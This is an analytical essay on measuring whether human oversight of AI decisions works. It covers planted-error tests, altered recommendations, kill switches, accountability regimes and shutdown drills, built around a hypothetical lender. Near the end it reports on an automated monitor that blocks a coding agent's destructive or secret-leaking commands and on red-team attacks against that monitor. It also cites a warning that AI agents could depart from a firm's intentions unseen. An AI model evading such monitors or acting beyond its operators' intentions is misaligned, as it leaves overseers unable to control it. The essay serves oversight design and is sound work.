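Airports have used planted errors for years. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener is supposed to spot it. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) says on its page *Covert Testing* that it has tens of thousands of these images and regularly adds new ones based on intelligence.

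GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the office that examines federal agencies for Congress, describes how the TSA uses the scores. Managers check them every month, and a screener who falls below a target has to retrain. The TSA may replace an image that nearly everyone catches with a harder one, and it reconsiders images that many people miss in case they are unrealistically difficult. This makes sense for training, but if a lender kept removing its easiest planted errors, its detection rate would fall even with no change in its reviewers.

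Nearly 14% of airports sent in no results in the 2013 fiscal year. Some new X-ray machines had software problems, so the test was off for a long time, and staff had to upload the results from some older machines by hand. The TSA had no regular process for checking that every airport had reported.

The TSA also has people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015, it decided that earlier results from one of these programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably too high. Local role players had carried out those tests, and the TSA has since hired a contractor to run independent validation tests. GAO does not blame the role players for the high scores, but the lender would still be wise to keep the reviewers' own managers out of its test.

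### Why people miss rare errors

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a target more often when it rarely appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people also tend to become less willing to say they have seen one and quicker to decide that nothing is there.

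Professionals are affected too. Radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic, where about 1% of all cases had cancer. Nine months after the planting ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists probably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

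Some kinds of error are much rarer than errors in general. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, studied millions of searches for illegal items in a game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

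This problem gets worse as AI improves. If the model's error rate fell from 3% to 0.3%, each of the lender's reviewers would see about 12 wrong recommendations a month among 4,000 cases, down from about 120. Suppose the careful reviewers' detection rate then fell from 60% to 30%. The lender would still be better off, because about 50 of the model's mistakes would get through each month instead of 288. But the reviewers would correct only about 22 mistakes a month, down from 432, and they would do more harm than good unless their false overrides also fell from 48 to below 22.

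Most of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures, and it may not apply to people reading loan files. The lender could check whether it does by repeating its planted-error test as the model improves.

Planting errors can also change how well people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a rare T or O among similar letters. Adding extra targets made the students better at finding the real ones, apparently because targets seemed more common. When all the extra targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. If the lender planted only forged payslips, its reviewers would probably get better at spotting them, and the test score would rise without any improvement on other errors.

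Sixty planted errors add little to the number reviewers see if the model already makes 720 mistakes. If it made only 72, the planted errors would nearly double that number, so the lender should spread them over most of a year.

An exercise that makes reviewers more suspicious can also lead them to override correct recommendations. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker's students had no such increase. If the lender's false override rate rose by one percentage point, reviewers would override another 233 correct recommendations a month, and the detection rate would have to rise by 32 points to make up for it.

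### Physicians with an AI system that got worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November, reports a trial in which the researchers deliberately made an AI system less reliable. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told them the AI system had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it.

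The researchers had edited the recommendations so that the system was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. They overruled the system often, since anyone who followed it on all of the last ten would have scored zero. But only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed some.

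Half the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, and could then change it. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think about a case before they can rely on a machine. It showed no sign of the expected benefit. In the last ten cases, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be partly luck.

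The physicians' first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, and after the first ten cases they were more accurate on average than the final answers. Some physicians gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the system. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

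The trial covered one narrow task in a laboratory, with no patient to examine, and the system failed faster and more completely than most real ones would. Neely still doubts that a credit officer who approves an AI agent's work fifty times a day would do better, and the lender's reviewers each approve about 200 cases a day.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had better results with cognitive forcing, finding in *To Trust or to Think* that it can reduce overreliance on AI. The results may differ because a first opinion helps only if people are willing to defend it. A physician who is unsure they heard a murmur may easily drop that opinion, whereas a loan officer who has found £310 a month going to an undeclared lender can point to a fact. This is a guess, but the loan officer's employer could test it by having half its reviewers judge cases before seeing the AI's recommendation during a planted-error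 test.

Recording the first view is still useful even if it does not improve decisions. Without that record, Schlicker and colleagues could not have shown that physicians abandoned correct answers.

They propose two standards for successful oversight. People working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. The physicians scored below the AI's 90% in the first ten cases, and after that they did worse than their own unassisted answers. The lender's 984 wrong decisions fail the first standard but would easily pass the second if the reviewers would make 2,400 mistakes working alone, so a lender should say which standard it means. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding goal "synergy", where people and AI together do better than either could alone.

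### The same file with opposite recommendations

Planted errors cannot test reviewers on cases where experts disagree about the right answer. For those, the lender can make two copies of a file that differ only in the model's recommendation. One reviewer sees a recommendation to lend and another sees a recommendation to refuse, with chance deciding who gets which. After doing this with many files, the lender calculates:

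movement = share of loans granted when the model says lend − share granted when it says refuse

Suppose the lender uses 100 files, and reviewers grant 90 of the loans when the model recommends lending and 20 when it recommends refusing. The movement is then 70 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 80. At 2.1 minutes each, the 200 decisions take 7 hours of reviewers' time. The lender should assign reviewers afresh for each file, because if the three strictest reviewers saw all the recommendations to refuse, their strictness could explain part of the movement.

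Full movement, 100 points, means that the decision always follows the recommendation, so the reviewers add nothing on these files, however long they spend on them. No movement means that the reviewers decide independently of the model. The lender is then paying for a model that does not affect its decisions, and the lender's applicants lose out if the model is more accurate than the reviewers.

A lender should normally want reviewers' decisions to move partly with the model's recommendation. A reviewer who knows that the model is right 97% of the time has good reason to give it weight, especially in a close case. It therefore helps to measure clear cases and close calls separately. Good reviewers might move 60 points on close calls and only 5 on clear cases. Reviewers who move 70 points on both are probably not using what is in the file.

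This test also helps answer the US Chamber of Commerce's objection to Colorado's rules, that agreement with a tool does not prove the tool influenced anyone. Two groups of reviewers who see identical files should make similar decisions, so a 70-point gap between them is strong evidence of influence. That evidence is about the reviewers in general, though, and does not show whether the tool affected the decision on any particular applicant.

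### A judge who saw the scores in half the cases

Researchers cannot ethically give a judge a false risk score for a real defendant, but they can withhold the real score. In the Dane County trial, court staff gave the judge a printed risk assessment and a recommendation only when the case number was even. The judge also had a police account of the arrest, and sometimes information from the lawyers about the person's job or family.

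*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases and found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge released people on a signed promise to return, with no cash bail, in 705 cases with the assessment (about 74%) and 705 without it (about 75%).

That looks like no movement at all. But Ben-Michael and colleagues later published the decisions separately for each recommendation, using slightly updated data. Their counts work out as follows:

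| Tool's recommendation | Judge set cash bail without seeing it | Judge set cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Release on a signed promise | 15% | 11% |

The judge moved towards the tool's recommendations in both directions, and the two shifts almost cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only the overall bail rates would have missed them. Agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points to 75.5%, but the judge's decisions did not become more accurate.

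*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, says that judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. "Followed" is misleading, because decisions made without seeing the recommendations matched them about as often.

Decisions normally differ less between cases with and without a recommendation than between cases with opposite recommendations, so the judge's 5.6 points are not comparable with the lender's 70. Withholding the recommendation has the advantage of working on live cases. The lender could hide it in 500 random files a month, have reviewers decide those files from the documents alone, and compare their decisions with those in files where reviewers saw the recommendation. At 8 minutes a file, the reviews would take about 67 hours a month.

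Such a comparison would show whether the model helps the reviewers, but the lender also has to compare their decisions with the model's own to find out whether the reviewers improve on the model. According to *Man and machine*, Green and Chen found in 2019 that people who received an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people without it, but did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

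### What inspectors can see

Ireland's central bank examined its fund managers with questionnaires, documents and meetings. An auditor could examine the lender in the same way, and could also re-decide a sample of closed files. The mistakes in those files are real, so nobody has to argue about whether they are realistic, as they might with planted errors. But real mistakes are scarce, and at a 3% error rate an auditor would have to reread about 2,000 files to find 60 wrong recommendations, which would take 267 hours at 8 minutes per file.

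An auditor can learn the reasons for a bad score by visiting the site. Reviewers who catch 15% of planted errors may have too little time, know too little about lending, or have a manager who complains about overrides. Talking to the reviewers is more likely to reveal the cause than planting another 60 errors.

Planted errors would be hard to use on a fund manager. If a manager in Dublin gets one report a month from New York, a supervisor who planted a mistake in every report for a year would have only 12 results, and the manager would have had no accurate reports. The supervisor could instead give the manager an old report with a known mistake and see whether anyone finds it. Measuring the share of planted errors that reviewers catch works better for AI oversight, because people reviewing AI recommendations make thousands of similar decisions.

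Link's staff failed to make Woodford's firm act. They might still have done well on a test of whether they noticed mistakes, so planted errors or altered recommendations might not have exposed the problem.

### Deceiving staff, harming applicants and spotting the tests

Planting errors means deceiving people at work. The lender can reduce the deception by telling reviewers that tests happen all year, without saying which files are tests. The radiologists in the mammogram study had all given written consent. Reviewers may come to like the tests. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airport screeners said that false threat images made the job more engaging, and detection rates rose at airports that adopted the images.

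Punishing reviewers for poor results is riskier, because a reviewer who could lose a bonus for missing a planted error has a reason to reject anything doubtful. The harm from extra false overrides could easily outweigh the benefit of catching more errors. The lender should at first use the scores to judge the process as a whole. If the scores are poor, it should start by giving reviewers more training or more time.

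Invented applicants cannot be harmed, and 60 extra files add only about two hours to the reviewers' monthly work. Altered recommendations are more dangerous, so the lender should use them only on closed files with the names changed. If it does use one on a live application, someone other than the reviewer being tested must decide the case properly before the lender tells the applicant anything.

Real applicants are more likely to be harmed if the lender does not act on a bad result. If reviewers catch only 15% of the model's mistakes, they miss about 612 every month. A lender that knows this and only schedules another test knowingly leaves the affected applicants with the wrong decision.

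Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Invented applicants might have unusually tidy documents or no earlier contact with the lender, and a reviewer who spots one will tell the others. The lender should retire files after using them and check whether reviewers get better at catching planted errors over time without improving on a random sample of real cases. It can also mix planted files with real ones and ask a few reviewers to pick out the fakes. If they do clearly better than chance, the detection rate from those files probably overstates how often reviewers catch errors in real cases.

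## The power to stop, change or replace the system

Even if reviewers catch every planted error, the hypothetical lender's model can keep making the same mistakes until someone changes its settings, makes the vendor fix it, or switches it off. Fund law emphasizes this kind of control more than control over single decisions. A fund manager in Dublin rarely vetoes a trade made by a firm in New York, but it can dismiss the firm.

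### Dismissing a delegate

When a fund manager dismisses its delegate, the European Commission requires the manager to continue the work itself or move it to another firm.

The manager can lose both options without any change to its contract. It loses the first if no comparable firm exists, or if every comparable firm would need months to take over. It loses the second more gradually, as the employees who once did the work leave and it sees no reason to replace them. Its rights may then be impossible to use in practice, which is one of the situations that make a manager a letterbox.

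Sometimes a product depends on the delegate who runs it. Link removed Woodford's firm in October 2019, four months after suspending the fund, and decided to wind the fund up instead of reopening it under another manager. Investors had bought a fund with Woodford's name on it. An overseer who expects that dismissing the delegate will end the product has a strong reason to delay.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit plan for any technology supplier that supports an important function. They must test the plan, identify alternatives, and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. Before signing a contract, they must also consider how hard the supplier would be to replace.

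If the lender dismissed its vendor, it would need to test a new model on its own applicants before relying on it, which could take months. Until then, it would have six reviewers who are used to checking recommendations and may be out of practice at deciding without them. A cheap precaution is to keep an older, simpler scorecard in working order. The scorecard would make more mistakes than the model, but it would make the lender's threat to leave the vendor credible.

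### Stopping a trading algorithm

EU rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, require investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able to reach, at any time, somebody who does. Firms must test their continuity arrangements every year and be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

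Knight Capital, an American trading firm, showed in August 2012 why a firm needs to prepare for stopping or changing a system. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and left old code on the eighth. In 45 minutes, its system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. The system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

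Knight's staff could have disconnected the system at any point, but they had no procedure that required them to stop it before looking for the fault. A lender that can switch off its model needs such a rule, because the people who understand the model best will usually want to diagnose the problem while leaving it running.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made. Similarly, switching off a credit model does not help the people it wrongly refused last week. The lender can find them only if its records show which version of the model handled each application.

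### A named senior manager

Somebody also has to be responsible for using the switch. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each firm tells its regulators what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this before the regime started, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

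A regulator has used the regime to penalise a manager who relied too heavily on a supplier. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by Sabis, a company owned by TSB's Spanish parent. Many customers could not get into their accounts, and TSB did not return to normal until December. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance from Sabis about its readiness to run the platform.

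It is less clear who would answer for an AI system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regime prescribes no senior manager responsibility for AI, so each firm has to decide for itself who is responsible. It also thinks the regime "does not provide a full answer" when a firm uses AI to replace human decisions. In 2026, the Mills Review, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, left the regime as it was, although A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects clarification on more autonomous systems. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle (2026), in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, complained that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

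### Green's case against relying on reviewers

If managers can control the whole system, relying on reviewers at all may be a mistake. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). One of the two flaws he found is that people can't do what the policies ask. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that human overseers do not reliably protect anyone from an algorithm's errors, biases or inflexibility.

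The second flaw is that the policies make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency that doubts a tool can buy it anyway on the grounds that a person will make the final decision, but that person's oversight gives false security. If the tool then harms people, the agency and the vendor can shift responsibility to the employee who signed off on the decision.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

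The best part of Green's proposal is that it requires institutions to test human oversight before relying on it. The lender in the last section was already relying on its reviewers when it discovered that they caught 15% of planted errors. The proposal also allows for cases where people do help, like the child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, because an agency could present that evidence.

Public approval is harder to apply to a private lender, which has no voters, though a financial supervisor could demand the same justification. The people who approve a model before launch also can't anticipate every update to it, so somebody still needs the power to withdraw approval later.

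### What supervisors said in 2026

Some financial supervisors have reached a similar view. In February, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that the "human-in-the-loop" model was breaking down. In May, officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also expressed doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that regulators consider checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make somebody responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before using AI.

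Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that relying on a person to check every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting the speech for Reuters, says the Bank was considering kill switches that could halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A firm's own switch would not be enough to stop one, because many firms' agents might react to the same event in the same way.

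That month, the FSB (2026) proposed 12 non-binding practices for financial firms, covering governance, the stages of an AI system's development and use, and risks from suppliers. In its report, the FSB warned that AI agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly, according to GMA Network. The Bank of Japan has since announced the final report.

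The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI in November 2025. Firms would list all the AI they use and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Controls would include human oversight, testing, monitoring and supplier management, and would be stronger for uses with higher ratings. In the EU, ESMA told investment firms in 2024 that their management bodies remain responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The 2025 opinion from EIOPA, which coordinates insurance supervisors, treated human oversight as one of several controls, alongside data governance, record-keeping and robustness.

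These supervisors are asking managers to control the process, which is roughly what fund law has always required of the manager in Dublin. None of the supervisors wants to abolish human review.

### What control over the whole system misses

A system can work well on average and still treat some people badly. Suppose an update makes the lender's model wrongly refuse half of the 200 applicants a month who have recently changed their surname, because it can no longer match them to their credit history. If 3% of that group got a wrong recommendation before the update, the number of wrong recommendations in the group rises from 6 to 100 a month. The lender's total rises from 720 to 814, or 3.4% of all cases. A random sample of 1,000 files would include only about eight of these applicants, so a manager watching the overall error rate would probably see nothing unusual.

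A reviewer with enough time could spot the problem in a single file, and so could the applicant, who knows about the other surname. Letting applicants appeal easily to someone who can reverse the refusal would therefore help, especially if the lender looks for patterns in the appeals, but many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

Making a named person responsible doesn't solve this, because that person's control can be nominal too. An executive might be responsible for 40 models and, every quarter, sign a one-page report that the vendor wrote about each. Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone". The threat of a fine should make executives more careful, but in TSB's case a fine took five years.

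So control over the whole system can't replace all review of individual cases, but it should count for more than a signature on every file. A manager who finds the fault behind the 100 wrong refusals can correct all of them and prevent next month's, while a reviewer who overrides one refusal helps only that applicant.

### When users approve 97% of requests

AI agents make approving every step even less practical. Suppose the lender replaces its model with an agent that takes ten actions on each application, such as requesting a bank statement or emailing an employer. The six reviewers would then have to approve 240,000 actions a month, with less than 13 seconds for each.

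Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users also give up more control as they gain experience. New users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions.

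Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% alone does not show that users were careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test similar to planting errors. The test gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of each tester's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

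Anthropic's replacement for approval is an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped 6 that the check allowed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%). These figures don't show how often the check blocks safe commands, which matters for the same reason that false overrides do.

In August, Anthropic began making this check the default for many users. It blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outsider. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

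Users of the same agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes before it starts work. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but people seem much more willing to exercise control over one important decision than over many small ones. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the Mills Review expected people to move in this direction, towards setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes.

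But the automated check is another delegate, and it comes from the company that makes the agent. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* suggests that banks will face the same arrangement. An organisation that relies on one AI system to watch another should have somebody independent attack the system that does the watching. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to attack its check, and the share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The organisation also needs to be able to replace the check without replacing the agent.

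### Shutdown drills

An auditor can test whether the lender can stop its model by asking for a shutdown at an inconvenient time, perhaps on a Friday afternoon when the usual engineer is away, and measuring how long it takes. The shutdown should count as complete only when no applications remain in the model or its queue. The auditor should also check that the lender sends no letters based on recommendations made after the shutdown order, and test whether it can restart the model safely.

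The time it takes to switch the model off is only part of the delay:

wrong recommendations before the stop = recommendations per hour × error rate × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to stop)

If the lender is open 160 hours a month, the model makes 150 recommendations an hour. Suppose an update doubles its error rate to 6%. Staff take 80 working hours to notice, managers take 8 to decide, and engineers take 1 to switch the model off. By then the model has made 13,350 recommendations, about 800 of them wrong. An instant off switch would have prevented only 9 of those errors, while noticing in half the time would have prevented 360.

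Knight's system made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so a fast switch matters far more in trading than in lending. If a lender checks its error rate only once a quarter, a problem could go unnoticed for up to three months, and a one-second switch would do little to limit the harm.

### A week without the model

Switching a system off may be easy, but it can harm the people who depend on it. A lender that stops using its model may leave people waiting for money they need, and a benefits office that does the same could cause much worse harm. An auditor should therefore check whether the organisation can work without the system for a week.

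The lender receives about 6,000 applications a week, and its six reviewers have 210 hours to review them. At 8 minutes a file, they can decide 1,575, leaving more than 4,400 applicants waiting. To stop the system, the lender would have to borrow staff, use its old scorecard, or stop taking applications. Any of these could be a reasonable plan if the lender has tried it.

Turning the model off for a full week would be an expensive test, so the lender could start by having reviewers decide a random tenth of its applications without it, which would take 80 hours. If the reviewers decide correctly in 90% of cases and the model in 97%, they will make about 60 mistakes in those 600 files, compared with 18 for the model. To protect the applicants, the lender could run the model in the background and have an experienced loan officer settle any disagreement before a decision goes out. This would give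 the reviewers practice and measure their skill, but only a real shutdown would reveal problems such as a payment system that won't accept an application without a score.

### Changes forced on the supplier

The auditor should also ask for a list of changes the lender demanded from its vendor, with the date of each request, the vendor's answer, and the outcome. Updates the vendor sent to all its customers don't count. The best evidence is a change the vendor resisted and then made, or a feature the lender switched off after the vendor refused to fix it.

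A short list may mean that the model works well or that the lender has no bargaining power. A small lender can't expect a large AI company to redesign its product, and this position will be common because, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, financial firms depend increasingly on a few cloud and AI providers. But a lender that can't change its model can still restrict it, for example by sending every self-employed applicant to a person. A lender that can't change, restrict or stop using the system can hardly claim to control it.

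### Thresholds set in advance

Managers under pressure can easily find a reason to wait another month before acting. Setting a threshold beforehand makes waiting harder, as long as they also specify what must be done and who must do it. For example, the lender could check a random 1,000 files a month and suspend the latest update if 40 or more contain a wrong recommendation. At the usual error rate of 3%, chance alone would trigger a false alarm about once every two years. If the error rate doubled to 6%, the check would almost certainly detect the increase that month.

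The record of past breaches is better evidence of oversight than the policy. An auditor should look for a month when the lender crossed the threshold and check whether the named person acted on time. If the lender instead raised the threshold or changed how it counts mistakes, as Link did with its liquidity measure, the auditor should treat the threshold as nominal until the lender can justify the change.

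A lender that has never crossed its threshold has no such record, but the auditor can test it with the consent of a director who keeps the test secret. The auditor replaces one month's results with a set that contains 45 wrong recommendations and waits to see whether anybody orders the suspension.
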